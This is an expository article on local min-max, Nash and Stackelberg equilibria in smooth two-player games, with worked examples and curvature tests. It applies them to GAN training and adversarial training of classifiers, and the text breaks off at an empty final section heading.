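# Local min-max equilibria in zero-sum and general-sum games, and their use in adversarial machine learning

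## What is a local equilibrium, and why does it matter who moves first?

A local min-max equilibrium is a kind of solution to a game in which one player moves first and tries to make a quantity small, and the other sees that move and tries to make the quantity large. A pair of choices is a local min-max equilibrium if the first player cannot do better by a small change, once the second player has made its best nearby reply. Machine learning researchers took the idea from game theory and optimisation because several training methods set two learners against each other in this way. The best known are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images and other data, and adversarial training, which makes a classifier more resistant to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

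### Players, costs and replies

The leader, who moves first, chooses x, and the follower chooses y. Each choice is a list of real numbers that can vary continuously. If a player is a neural network, the list contains all its weights and may have millions of entries. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) give each player a cost to minimise that depends on both choices, f1(x, y) for the leader and f2(x, y) for the follower. In a zero-sum game, one cost is the negative of the other, so both can be written with a single function f, where f1 = f and f2 = -f. The leader then chooses x to minimise f, and the follower chooses y to maximise it. In a general-sum game, the costs need not sum to zero, so a change can help both players or hurt both.

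*Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics*, lecture notes by Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018), gives a small example of a general-sum game. Two friends want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films. If they go together, the one who gets their preferred film receives a payoff of 7 and the other receives 4. If they go separately, both receive 0. (Payoffs are costs with the sign reversed.) A best response is a player's optimal reply to the other's choice, which here is always to go to the same film. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Going together to either film is a Nash equilibrium. If the friends may randomise, which is called using mixed strategies, there is a third equilibrium, in which each picks their own preferred film with probability 7/11. They then often end up at different films,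 and each has an expected payoff of only about 2.5.

Now suppose one friend buys a ticket first and shows it to the other. The other follows, and the first friend gets 7. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution concept for games with an order of play. If r(x) is the follower's best response to x, the leader chooses x to minimise f1(x, r(x)), its own cost after the reply, and the follower then plays r(x).

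If the follower has several equally good replies, the definition has to specify which one the leader should expect. Fiez and colleagues use the reply that is worst for the leader, while the "strong" version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the best. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that the choice makes no difference to the leader in a zero-sum game, because replies that are equally good for the follower give the same value of f and are therefore equally good for the leader.

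Whether moving first helps a player depends on the game and on which strategies the leader can commit to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* cites a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This guarantee depends on the leader being able to randomise. A neural network in training has a single setting of its weights at each step, which is a pure strategy, and when players are limited to pure strategies in a zero-sum game, moving first is never better than moving second.

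### Slopes and curvatures

The tests for these equilibria use the gradient and Hessian of f. The gradient lists the slope of f along each variable and points in the direction in which f rises fastest. A stationary point is one where every slope is zero. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change, and so how f curves. It is positive definite if f curves upward in every direction, like the inside of a bowl, and negative definite if f curves downward in every direction, like the top of a dome. With only one variable, the Hessian is a single number, and the test depends only on its sign.

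In a two-player game, the Hessian splits into blocks. The block f_xx holds the curvature when only x moves, f_yy holds the curvature when only y moves, and f_xy holds the effect of a move in y on the slopes in x. Suppose each player controls one number and f = x² - y², which x minimizes and y maximizes. The origin is stationary, with f_xx = 2 and f_yy = -2. It is a minimum along x and a maximum along y, so neither player can gain by moving alone. This kind of point is a saddle.

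A function is convex if it never curves downward, and concave if it never curves upward. A game is convex-concave when f is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The example above is convex-concave, but games between neural networks almost never are.

### Two such games in machine learning

A GAN consists of two networks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator G to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator D to the police. The generator turns random noise z into a fake sample G(z). The discriminator takes a sample s and outputs D(s), an estimate of the probability that s is real. They play the zero-sum game

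min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(s)] + E[log(1 - D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, taken over real samples in the first term and over noise in the second. V is high when the discriminator labels both kinds correctly. The generator leads, so the cost that counts for it is V after the best discriminator has replied. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that reply for idealised players who may pick any function at all. If real samples have density p_data(s) and fakes have density p_g(s), the best discriminator is D(s) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_g(s)). Put back into V, it leaves the generator with a cost of -log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie that is zero only when they are equal. The idealised generator therefore does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better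 than answer 1/2 everywhere. Many GANs in use depart from this objective and are general-sum, often because of added regularisation terms, as Fiez and colleagues point out.

Adversarial training starts from a weakness of image classifiers: a change too small for a person to see can make the network assign the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem. Let θ be the classifier's weights, s an image with correct label c, and L the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. Let S be the set of changes δ that the attacker may make; Mądry and colleagues capped how far any single pixel could move. Training then means solving

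min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, s + δ, c) ].

The defender chooses the classifier's parameters θ first, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of θ. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker chooses a separate perturbation δ for each image. If the loss on an image is small even at the inner maximum, no perturbation in S can fool the classifier on that image.

The purpose of the training determines the order of play. In adversarial training, the developer moves first because an attacker studies the classifier after its release. In a GAN, the generator moves first because its fakes should be ones that no discriminator of the given type could detect, not just the current one. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) built on this observation in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, noting that most earlier papers had analysed both applications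 with equilibria from simultaneous games, although the standard formulations of both are sequential. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) also treats adversarial training as sequential, with the minimising player moving first.

### When the order changes the answer

Min-max is the value of f when x moves first, and max-min is the value when y moves first. For any x and y, the lowest value f can take against that y is at most f(x, y), which is at most the highest value f can take against that x. This includes the x and y that each player would choose when moving first, so max-min never exceeds min-max. Each player therefore does at least as well by moving second.

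For convex-concave games, the two values are equal if the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. John von Neumann proved the original version of this minimax theorem, and *EXOTIC* (2025) gives Sion's general form, which covers every continuous convex-concave f. Daskalakis and colleagues explain the link to Nash equilibria: if the minimising player gets the same value whether it moves first or second, it gains nothing from knowing the other player's strategy in advance, and the same holds for the other player.

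Buchanan and colleagues go further and state that whenever the two values agree, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, which is slightly too strong. If f = xy, with x and y both between -1 and 1, a leader choosing x has to pick 0. This leaves the follower indifferent, so x = 0, y = 1 is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because against y = 1 the first player would switch to x = -1. The claim does hold when the follower's best reply is unique. Even without this condition, every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a Stackelberg equilibrium.

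When f is not convex-concave, the two values can differ. Let f = (x - y)², where one player chooses x to minimise f, the other chooses y to maximise it, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. This f is convex in both x and y, whereas the theorem requires it to be concave in y. If the minimiser moves first, the best choice is x = 1/2; the maximiser then chooses 0 or 1, and f = 1/4. If the maximiser moves first, the minimiser chooses the same number, and f = 0. There is no Nash equilibrium without randomisation, because one player can always do better by changing their choice. If the maximiser can randomise, moving first is no longer a disadvantage, in line with von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. When the maximiser commits to a coin flip between 0 and 1, the minimiser's best response is x = 1/2, and f is again 1/4.

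The order of moves can matter in GANs because the players choose network weights. If they could choose distributions and functions directly, V would be linear in the fake density and concave in D, and the order would not affect the value. A discriminator that moved first could secure -log 4 by outputting 1/2 everywhere. In terms of weights, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the game is nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the classical conditions for swapping min and max fail. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that for networks "the proofs do not apply", and relied instead on how well such networks perform in practice.

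In mode collapse, a common failure, the generator produces only a few kinds of output, such as many pictures of the same dog. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that a swap of min and max may be responsible. If the generator replies to a given discriminator, its best reply is to send every noise input to the single point which that discriminator rates most likely to be real. This strategy fails if the generator moves first, because the discriminator then learns to reject that point. Standard training updates both networks by gradient steps and does not specify which one leads. Goodfellow wrote that practitioners hope it will behave like min-max, "but it often behaves like max min".

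### Why settle for a local solution

A leader-follower solution over the whole space exists under mild conditions. Jin and colleagues note that it is enough for f to be continuous and for the players' sets to be closed and bounded. However, no method can find this solution efficiently in general. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument. If f(x, y) = g(x), then y has no influence and the game reduces to minimizing an arbitrary nonconvex function g, which no method can do efficiently in general. Min-max problems include this task as a special case, so they are at least as hard.

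Switching to Nash equilibria does not help. According to *STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (2022), it is NP-hard even to decide whether the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium, and although the sequential game does have a solution, computing one is also NP-hard. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.) The exception is convex-concave games, which can be solved with a number of evaluations of f and its gradient that grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy.

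Ordinary minimisation faces the same obstacle, so people settle for a point where no small step goes further down, instead of the lowest point overall, or at least for an approximate stationary point, where the slope is nearly zero. Gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated slope. Local definitions for games follow this model, but the points they describe can be much harder to find. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, finding even an approximate stationary point of a min-max problem takes exponentially many evaluations. Still, one can often check whether a given point meets a local definition by using the derivatives at that point.

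The most obvious local notion shrinks the Nash equilibrium to a neighbourhood. A point (a, b) is a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if, for all x close to a and all y close to b,

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b).

On the left, the follower cannot raise f by a small move while the leader stays put. On the right, the leader cannot lower f by a small move while the follower stays put. Jin and colleagues list the corresponding tests for smooth f and players free to move in every direction. At a local Nash equilibrium, both gradients must be zero, and f must not curve downward in x or upward in y. A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if f curves strictly upward in x (f_xx positive definite) and strictly downward in y (f_yy negative definite). In a general-sum game, the same idea applies to each player's own cost.

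### A game with no local Nash equilibrium

This definition has a serious defect, which Jin and colleagues show with the simple function f = sin(x + y), where one player chooses the number x and the other chooses y. Its graph is a series of parallel waves running diagonally across the plane. The slopes in x and y both equal cos(x + y), so the stationary points are those where x + y is π/2 plus a whole multiple of π. These points form the crests, where f = 1, and the troughs, where f = -1.

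Both curvatures, f_xx and f_yy, equal -sin(x + y), so they are both -1 on a crest and both +1 in a trough. A local Nash equilibrium would need f_xx to be at least zero and f_yy to be at most zero. This is impossible because the two are equal and never zero at a stationary point. The minimising player can lower f by moving in either direction from a crest, and the maximising player can raise it by moving in either direction from a trough. So the game has no local Nash equilibrium, and therefore no global one.

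Fixing an order of play removes the difficulty. If x moves first, the follower can always answer with y = π/2 - x, which makes the sum π/2 and the value 1. All choices of x are therefore equally good for the leader, and every point on a crest is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If y moves first, x can bring the value back to -1 in the same way, and the equilibria are the points in the troughs. Min-max is 1 and max-min is -1, the widest gap this function allows.

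The follower can achieve this with a small move. Suppose play starts on the crest at x = 0, y = π/2. If x shifts to 0.1 while y stays fixed, f drops to about 0.995, and this small gain for x is why the point fails the Nash test. But y can undo the drop completely by shifting 0.1 in the opposite direction. The leader gains nothing from a small deviation if the follower can respond with an equally small one, so crest points that fail the Nash test can still satisfy a local definition that allows for the response.

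## What exactly is a local min-max equilibrium?

On the crests of sin(x + y), the follower can undo any small deviation by the leader by moving the same distance. In other games, the follower may need to move further than the leader, or only a fraction as far. Jin and colleagues' definition therefore uses separate radii for the leader's deviation and the follower's reply.

### The definition

A point (a, b) is a local min-max equilibrium of f if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to 0 as δ shrinks to 0, such that for every δ between 0 and δ₀, every x within distance δ of a and every y within distance δ of b,

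f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within distance h(δ) of b.

Many papers call a local min-max equilibrium a "local minimax point". A local Nash equilibrium has the same left-hand inequality, but its last term is f(x, b). In a local min-max equilibrium, the follower sees x and picks the best reply within h(δ) of b, and this reply has to bring f back to at least its original value. On the crests of sin(x + y), h(δ) = δ is enough.

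The definition puts no limit on the ratio of the two radii, and the exact form of h hardly matters. If the follower can restore the value within some radius, it can also do so within any larger one, because the same replies are still available. We can therefore replace h with a larger function that still shrinks to zero and is also increasing or continuous, and Jin and colleagues prove that requiring either property leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local min-max equilibrium with h(δ) = 0, because the leader can't gain by moving to a nearby point even if the follower doesn't respond.

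### Why the reply radius must shrink to zero

If h(δ) could stay above some fixed size as δ shrinks, the follower could respond to a tiny deviation by jumping to a distant peak of f. Whether (a, b) counted as an equilibrium would then depend on the shape of f far from that point.

Jin and colleagues give an example where it matters whether the follower is limited to nearby responses. They use f = 0.2xy - cos y, with x between -1 and 1 and y between -2π and 2π. The leader chooses x to minimize f, and the follower chooses y to maximize it. At x = 0 the follower faces the curve -cos y, which has two peaks of height 1, at y = -π and y = π. A small positive x lowers the left peak to about 1 - 0.63x and raises the right one to about 1 + 0.63x, and a negative x does the opposite. Suppose play starts at (0, -π), where f = 1, and the leader moves to x = 0.1. If the follower stays near -π, it can get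 at most about 0.94, so the leader gains from the move. The leader loses only if the follower can cross to the other peak, where f is about 1.06. The point (0, -π) is therefore not a local min-max equilibrium, because the follower would have to jump a distance of about 2π to make up its loss, however small the leader's move.

Yuri Evtushenko proposed a similar notion in 1974. Under his definition, (a, b) is a solution if it is the global min-max solution of the game restricted to some neighbourhood of (a, b). The same example shows that this definition is not local. The whole rectangle is a neighbourhood of (0, -π), and the point is a global solution there, since any move by the leader raises one of the two peaks above 1. So (0, -π) meets Evtushenko's definition. If the rectangle is cut down to y between -2π and 0, nothing changes near the point, but the second peak is gone, and (0, -π) no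 longer meets the definition for any neighbourhood. Jin and colleagues prove that every local min-max equilibrium meets Evtushenko's definition, but the converse can fail, as it does here.

### The same definition without h

For a small number ε > 0, let g_ε(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within ε of b. This is the local maximum function, the best the follower can do against x without going further than ε from b. For continuous f, Jin and colleagues prove that (a, b) is a local min-max equilibrium exactly when two things hold:

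- b is a local maximum of f(a, y) as y varies;
- a is a local minimum of g_ε for every small enough ε.

This version is closer to the usual idea of a leader-follower game. The leader minimises the value left after the follower's reply, as in the global problem, but the follower can only choose replies from a small region around b. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) describes the leader as doing robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale, because it guards against the worst y in an arbitrarily small region.

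They also use this version to show how the definition differs from that of a local Nash equilibrium. The point a has to be a local minimum of g_ε for every small ε, but the neighbourhood in which it is the minimum may shrink with ε. Suppose instead that one neighbourhood of a works for every small ε. For any fixed x in that neighbourhood, as ε goes to zero, the follower is confined to b and g_ε(x) falls to f(x, b). This gives f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b), which is the leader's half of the local Nash condition. Zhang and colleagues call points with such a fixed neighbourhood uniformly local minimax points and show that, under mild continuity assumptions, they are the same as local Nash equilibria.

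### Tests based on slopes and curvatures

Checking the definition for every δ is tedious, so in practice people check derivatives instead. The tests below assume that f is smooth and that both players can move in every direction.

The first-order condition is that both gradients are zero. The follower's gradient is zero because b is a local maximum of f(a, ·). For the leader, let x be a point near a, and let y′ be the follower's best reply to x near b. Then f(x, y′) ≥ f(a, b) by definition, and f(a, b) ≥ f(a, y′) because b is the best nearby reply to a. So with the follower fixed at y′, moving from a to x does not lower f. As x approaches a, y′ approaches b, so the slope in x at (a, b) cannot be negative in any direction. The slope must therefore be zero, since a positive slope in one direction is a negative slope in the opposite one.

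The argument uses the requirement that h shrinks to zero in the step where y′ approaches b. At the point (0, -π) of the earlier example, the slope in x is -0.2π, or about -0.63. The argument does not apply there because the reply that kept the follower's payoff from falling was on the far side of the rectangle.

For the second-order tests, suppose first that each player controls a single number. Near a stationary point, if the leader moves by u and the follower by v, then f changes by approximately

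½ (f_xx u² + 2 f_xy uv + f_yy v²).

If f_yy is negative, this expression is a dome in v, with its top at v = -(f_xy / f_yy) u. After this reply the change in f is

½ (f_xx - f_xy² / f_yy) u².

With more variables, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, and the bracket becomes the Schur complement, f_xx - f_xy (f_yy)^-1 f_yx. This is the curvature the leader faces after accounting for the follower's reply. Jin and colleagues derive two tests from it.

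- **Necessary:** at a local min-max equilibrium, f does not curve upward in y in any direction. If f_yy is also negative definite, the Schur complement has no direction of downward curvature.
- **Sufficient:** a stationary point is a local min-max equilibrium if f_yy is negative definite and the Schur complement is positive definite.

Points that pass the sufficient test are called strict local min-max equilibria, and in zero-sum games they are the same as the differential Stackelberg equilibria of Fiez and colleagues. When f_yy is negative definite, the only difference between the two tests is that the necessary one allows the Schur complement to have zero curvature in some direction.

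The test for a strict local Nash equilibrium uses f_xx instead of the Schur complement. Because f_yy is negative definite, the term subtracted from f_xx is zero or negative, so the Schur complement is never smaller than f_xx. The follower's reply can only raise f and make the leader's deviation less attractive. A strict local min-max equilibrium can therefore have negative f_xx if the interaction f_xy is strong enough to outweigh it.

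### A worked example

Another example from Jin and colleagues is f = -x² + 5xy - y². Its slopes are -2x + 5y in x and 5x - 2y in y. Both are zero only at the origin, where f_xx = -2, f_yy = -2 and f_xy = 5.

The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. If the follower stays at y = 0, then f = -x², and the leader lowers f by moving in either direction. At x = 0.1, for instance, f is -0.01.

But the follower has a reply. Against a given x, the best y is where the slope 5x - 2y is zero, which is y = 5x/2. Substituting this gives

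f = -x² + 12.5x² - 6.25x² = 5.25x².

At x = 0.1 the follower moves to y = 0.25 and f rises to 0.0525, so the leader would have done better to stay at 0. The Schur complement is -2 - 5 × (-1/2) × 5 = 10.5. This matches the rise in f, since a curvature c adds ½cu² to the value at distance u, and ½ × 10.5 × 0.1² = 0.0525. The Schur complement is positive and the curvature in y is negative, so the origin is a strict local min-max equilibrium.

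The follower can stop the leader from gaining by moving about 0.21x rather than all the way to 5x/2, because the smaller move already brings f back to zero. A follower who can move at most ε can therefore only prevent gains from deviations by the leader of up to about 4.8ε. This range shrinks to zero as ε does, as it must at a local min-max equilibrium that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

Whether the origin is an equilibrium depends on the strength of the interaction between x and y, and on the order of play. If the coefficient 5 becomes c, the Schur complement is -2 + c²/2, which is positive only if c is above 2 or below -2. With c = 1, the follower's best reply to x is y = x/2, which still leaves f at -0.75x². The leader therefore gains by moving away from the origin, so the origin is not an equilibrium of either kind. If y moved first in the original game, x would reply, and the origin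 would have to be a local minimum in x. It is a local maximum in x, so it is not an equilibrium under that order of play.

The tests can also classify the stationary points of a game that has several. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) considers f = -y² + xy + x³ + x⁴, which has three: (0, 0), (-1/4, -1/8) and (-1/2, -1/4). The curvature f_yy is -2 everywhere, so the follower always has a single best reply, y = x/2. The Schur complement is 1/2 at the first and third points and -1/4 at the second, so only the first and third are local min-max equilibria. This matches what the leader faces after substituting the follower's reply into f, which gives x²(x + 1/2)², with local minima at x = 0 and x = -1/2 and a local maximum at x = -1/4. Neither local min-max equilibrium is a local Nash equilibrium. At both, f_xx is zero and f as a function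 of x alone has an inflection point, so the leader could lower f by moving in one direction if the follower did not react.

### Existence

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local minimum, so a local solution exists whenever a global one does. Neither is guaranteed in min-max problems, because the leader minimises a global maximum in the global problem but a local maximum under the local definition, and the two minima can be at different points.

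On its rectangle, the game f = 0.2xy - cos y has global min-max solutions at (0, -π) and (0, π), but neither is a stationary point. Jin and colleagues add a small term, -0.03x², to show that a global solution can also fail the curvature test. The term doesn't move the global solutions. At (0, -π), f_yy is -1, so the follower is at a strict local maximum, but the Schur complement is -0.06 + 0.04 = -0.02, so the point fails the test. A search that accepted only points passing the local tests would discard this global solution.

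A game can also have no local min-max equilibrium, even if both players choose from closed and bounded sets. Jin and colleagues give the example f = y² - 2xy, with x and y both between -1 and 1. Because f curves upward in y, the follower's variable, it can only have a local maximum in y at an edge, y = 1 or y = -1.

Suppose the follower is at y = 1. Then f = 1 - 2x, and the leader lowers f by increasing x. For any x below 1, the follower's best nearby reply is to stay at 1, so the leader can keep increasing x. At x = 1, f becomes y² - 2y, which has its minimum at y = 1, so the follower is no longer at a local maximum. No point with y = 1 is therefore a local equilibrium, and the same argument with the direction reversed rules out y = -1. The global solutions are (0, 1) and (0, -1), both with f = 1. The leader stays at x = 0 in these solutions because the follower would switch to the opposite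 edge if the leader moved to lower f, and a local definition does not consider that switch.

Jin and colleagues prove that global solutions are also local ones if, for every x, all the follower's local maxima are global maxima and f is strongly concave in y (curves strictly downward) around each of them. The curvature condition means that when the leader moves slightly, the follower's peak shifts by a distance at most proportional to that move. Because every local maximum is a global one, the shifted peak is still the follower's best reply anywhere. The simplest case is a function f that is strongly concave in y throughout. Researchers have established properties of this kind for several machine learning problems, but they may not hold when the follower is a neural network.

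Ma and colleagues weaken the condition. It is enough that, for every x near a, the distance from b to at least one globally best reply is at most a fixed multiple of the distance from a to x. This holds, for example, if f is smooth and its slope in y is always at least proportional to the distance from y to the nearest best reply. If the follower is unconstrained, this slope condition is equivalent to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, a common assumption in optimisation theory that is weaker than strong concavity and allows the follower to have many equally good replies.

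### When the follower's Hessian is singular

The sufficient test needs f_yy to be negative definite. If f_yy is singular, it has no inverse, so the Schur complement does not exist. This happens in ordinary applications. Ma and colleagues mention fair classification, in which a developer wants to minimize a classifier's loss on its worst category. One can write this as a game in which the follower chooses the weight on each category. The objective is a weighted sum of losses, which is linear in the weights, so f_yy is zero everywhere.

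*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a simple example, f = -x² + 2xy at the origin. When x = 0, f is zero whatever the follower does, so f_yy = 0. If the leader moves to x and the follower stays at 0, f drops to -x², but if the follower replies with y = x/2, f returns to zero. The origin is therefore a local min-max equilibrium with h(δ) = δ/2, although not a strict one. While f_yy is singular, the full Hessian, with rows (-2, 2) and (2, 0), has determinant -4 and is invertible.

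This game also shows how local and global solutions can differ. If y is unbounded, the follower can make f arbitrarily large whenever x is not zero, so the leader must choose 0, and every point (0, b) is a global min-max solution. The slope in x at (0, b) is 2b, so only the origin is stationary, and it is the only local equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that in quadratic games without constraints, the local min-max equilibria are exactly the global solutions that are also stationary. They warn against treating quadratic games as typical, because other games can have a local equilibrium but no global solution.

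### Calm equilibria

To handle singular cases, Ma and colleagues single out calm local min-max equilibria, where the follower's reply stays in proportion to the leader's deviation. An equilibrium is calm if one can take h(δ) = κδ for some constant κ. For example, the origin is calm for -x² + 2xy, with κ = 1/2. Every strict local min-max equilibrium is also calm, because the best reply there is approximately linear in the leader's move.

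Their example of an equilibrium that is not calm is f = -x² + 2xy³ - y⁶, which equals -(x - y³)². Its largest possible value is zero, which the follower can always reach by setting y to the cube root of x. This reply goes to zero as x does, so the origin is a local min-max equilibrium. If the leader moves by 0.001, however, the follower has to move by 0.1, which is a hundred times as far, and if the leader moves by 0.000001, the follower has to move ten thousand times as far. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no constant κ can bound it.

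Calmness matters because it makes second derivatives informative again. If u is a direction in which the leader might move and v a direction for the reply, Ma and colleagues prove that at a calm equilibrium of a smooth game without constraints, both gradients are zero, f_yy has no upward curvature, and for every u there is some v with

uᵀ f_xx u + 2uᵀ f_xy v + vᵀ f_yy v ≥ 0.

The condition applies even when f_yy is not invertible. If f_yy is negative definite, the condition reduces to the earlier one on the Schur complement. For -x² + 2xy, the expression is -2u² + 4uv, which is positive when v = u, so the origin satisfies the condition. For -(x - y³)², the expression is -2u² for every reply v, so the origin fails the condition even though it is a local min-max equilibrium. The reply that keeps this function from decreasing is too large, relative to the leader's move, for a second-order approximation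 to capture.

In general, the local Nash equilibria are a subset of the calm equilibria, which are a subset of the local min-max equilibria, and both inclusions can be strict. Ma and colleagues show that every local min-max equilibrium is calm when f_yy is negative definite.

The condition for calm equilibria is necessary but not sufficient. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that a stationary point can satisfy it, and even have an invertible full Hessian, without being a local maximum for the follower. For instance, adding y³ to the earlier example gives -x² + 2xy + y³, which has the same first and second derivatives at the origin and so also satisfies the condition. But at x = 0 the new function equals y³, so the follower gains by increasing y. No test that uses only first and second derivatives can distinguish the two games, even though only the original has an equilibrium at the origin. Hu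 and Simchi-Levi therefore designed a method that also compares values of f at nearby points.

Zhang and colleagues also derived first- and second-order conditions that cover singular f_yy and players with constraints. According to Ma and colleagues, checking these conditions at a point can require information from beyond it, such as the follower's locally best replies, whereas the conditions Ma and colleagues derived use only derivatives and constraints at the point itself. Zhang and colleagues proposed a wider solution concept as well, the local robust point, which does not require one player to move first. Every local min-max equilibrium is a local robust point, and every local robust point is stationary. The concept could therefore suit games without a clear order of play, but it lacks the leader-follower meaning that made the local min-max definition a natural fit for GANs and adversarial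 training.

### When the leader's choice limits the replies

So far the follower has had the same options whatever the leader did, but in some problems the leader's choice changes them. For example, when a network operator routes traffic, the routing determines which attacks on the network are possible. Such problems have coupled constraints, meaning that the follower chooses from a set Y(x) that depends on the leader's choice x.

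When the players' constraints are coupled, a player can do worse by moving second. Suppose x minimizes and y maximizes f = y, with both variables between 0 and 1 and x + y at most 1. If x moves first, it chooses x = 1, which forces y = 0 and gives f = 0. If y moves first, it chooses y = 1 and f = 1. Each player therefore does better by moving first, and max-min is larger than min-max. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a single linear constraint of this kind can make the problem NP-hard, even if f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y.

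Ma and Ye extend calm equilibria to these games. The definition stays the same except that the follower's replies must lie in Y(x) as well as within κδ of b. In the budget game, (1, 0) is a calm equilibrium with κ = 1 because if the leader gives up an amount t of the budget, the follower takes it and f rises from 0 to t.

The gradient of f is not zero at this point, so the first-order condition has to change. As usual in constrained optimisation, Ma and Ye add the constraints to f, each with a weight called a multiplier. If φ(x) ≤ 0 describes the leader's own constraints and ψ(x, y) ≤ 0 the coupled ones, the combined function is

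L = f + α φ(x) - β ψ(x, y),

where α and β are zero or positive, and are zero for any constraint that leaves slack. Under standard regularity assumptions on the constraints, every calm equilibrium has multipliers for which the gradient of L is zero in both x and y. The coupled constraint enters the leader's condition as well as the follower's, because a change in x also changes which replies are possible. In the budget game α and β are both 1. The leader's slope in f is zero, and what holds it at x = 1 is the effect that giving up budget would have on the follower.

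The second-order condition has the same form as before, with L in place of f. For every direction in which the leader's first-order change is zero, there must be a feasible reply direction and a choice of multipliers for which the second derivative of L is nonnegative. This condition is sufficient if the second derivative is strictly positive and the follower's own problem satisfies a strong second-order condition.

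In 2020, Dai and Zhang published optimality conditions for local min-max equilibria in coupled games. They assumed that the follower's best nearby reply is unique and varies smoothly with x. Ma and Ye show that every local min-max equilibrium is calm under this assumption, so the earlier results, though stated for local min-max equilibria in general, cover only calm ones. Ma and Ye also recover these results under weaker assumptions.

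## When does the Stackelberg refinement coincide with it in zero-sum games?

The tests for a strict local min-max equilibrium use a single function f, so they apply only to zero-sum games. A Stackelberg equilibrium is defined for any pair of cost functions. *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020) introduced a local version and a test for it based on derivatives. In zero-sum games, the points that pass this test are exactly the strict local min-max equilibria. This result doesn't cover equilibria where certain curvatures are zero, which are exceptional among smooth functions but hard to avoid in neural networks with redundant weights.

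### Local and differential Stackelberg equilibria

Let U be a set of choices around a for the leader, and V a set of choices around b for the follower. For each x, let R(x) contain the follower's best replies within V, meaning those with the lowest f2(x, y). The pair (a, b) is a local Stackelberg equilibrium on U and V if b belongs to R(a) and, for every x in U,

max of f1(a, y) over y in R(a) ≤ max of f1(x, y) over y in R(x).

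The maximum matters only when the follower has several equally good replies. The leader then expects the reply that is worst for the leader, as in the global definition.

Checking this inequality directly means working out the follower's reply to every x in U. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium instead has to meet four conditions at the point itself. Let D_y f2 stand for the slopes of f2 in y, D_yy f2 for its Hessian in y, and r(x) for the follower's reply near b. The conditions are:

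- D_y f2 is zero;
- D_yy f2 is positive definite, so the follower is at a strict local minimum of its own cost;
- the total derivative of the leader's cost, which is the derivative of f1(x, r(x)), is zero;
- the second derivative of f1(x, r(x)) is positive definite.

The definition that Fiez and colleagues published in 2019 omits the second condition and only requires r to solve D_y f2 = 0. Read literally, it allows points where the follower has chosen its worst reply. Take the zero-sum game f = x² + y², in which the follower maximises. The slope in y is zero only at y = 0, so r(x) = 0 and the leader's objective becomes x², which has a minimum at 0 and positive curvature. The origin therefore satisfies the definition, although y = 0 is the worst possible reply to every x. Fiez and colleagues clearly meant r to be a best response, since they describe it that way elsewhere in the 2019 paper.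 Jin and colleagues pointed out that the definition implicitly assumed a nondegenerate Hessian for the follower, and the 2020 version states the follower's condition in full.

### How the reply changes with the leader's choice

The leader's total derivative depends on r'(x), the rate at which the reply changes with x. The follower's first-order condition determines it. When the leader moves, the follower adjusts so that its slope stays at zero:

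D_y f2(x, r(x)) = 0 for every x near a.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to x. The leader's move changes the follower's slope directly, at the rate D_yx f2, and also through the reply, at the rate D_yy f2 times r'(x). The two effects have to cancel:

D_yx f2 + D_yy f2 r'(x) = 0, so r'(x) = -(D_yy f2)^-1 D_yx f2.

The last step requires D_yy f2 to be invertible. If it is, then by the implicit function theorem the equation has exactly one solution y = r(x) for each x near (a, b), and r is differentiable. The follower's response r(x) changes faster with x when the slope of f2 in y depends more strongly on x, or when f2 curves less sharply in y.

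The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative:

Df1 = D_x f1 + r'(x)ᵀ D_y f1 = D_x f1 - D_xy f2 (D_yy f2)^-1 D_y f1.

The first term is the direct effect of x on the leader's cost, and the second is the effect through the follower's reply.

### Why the two notions agree

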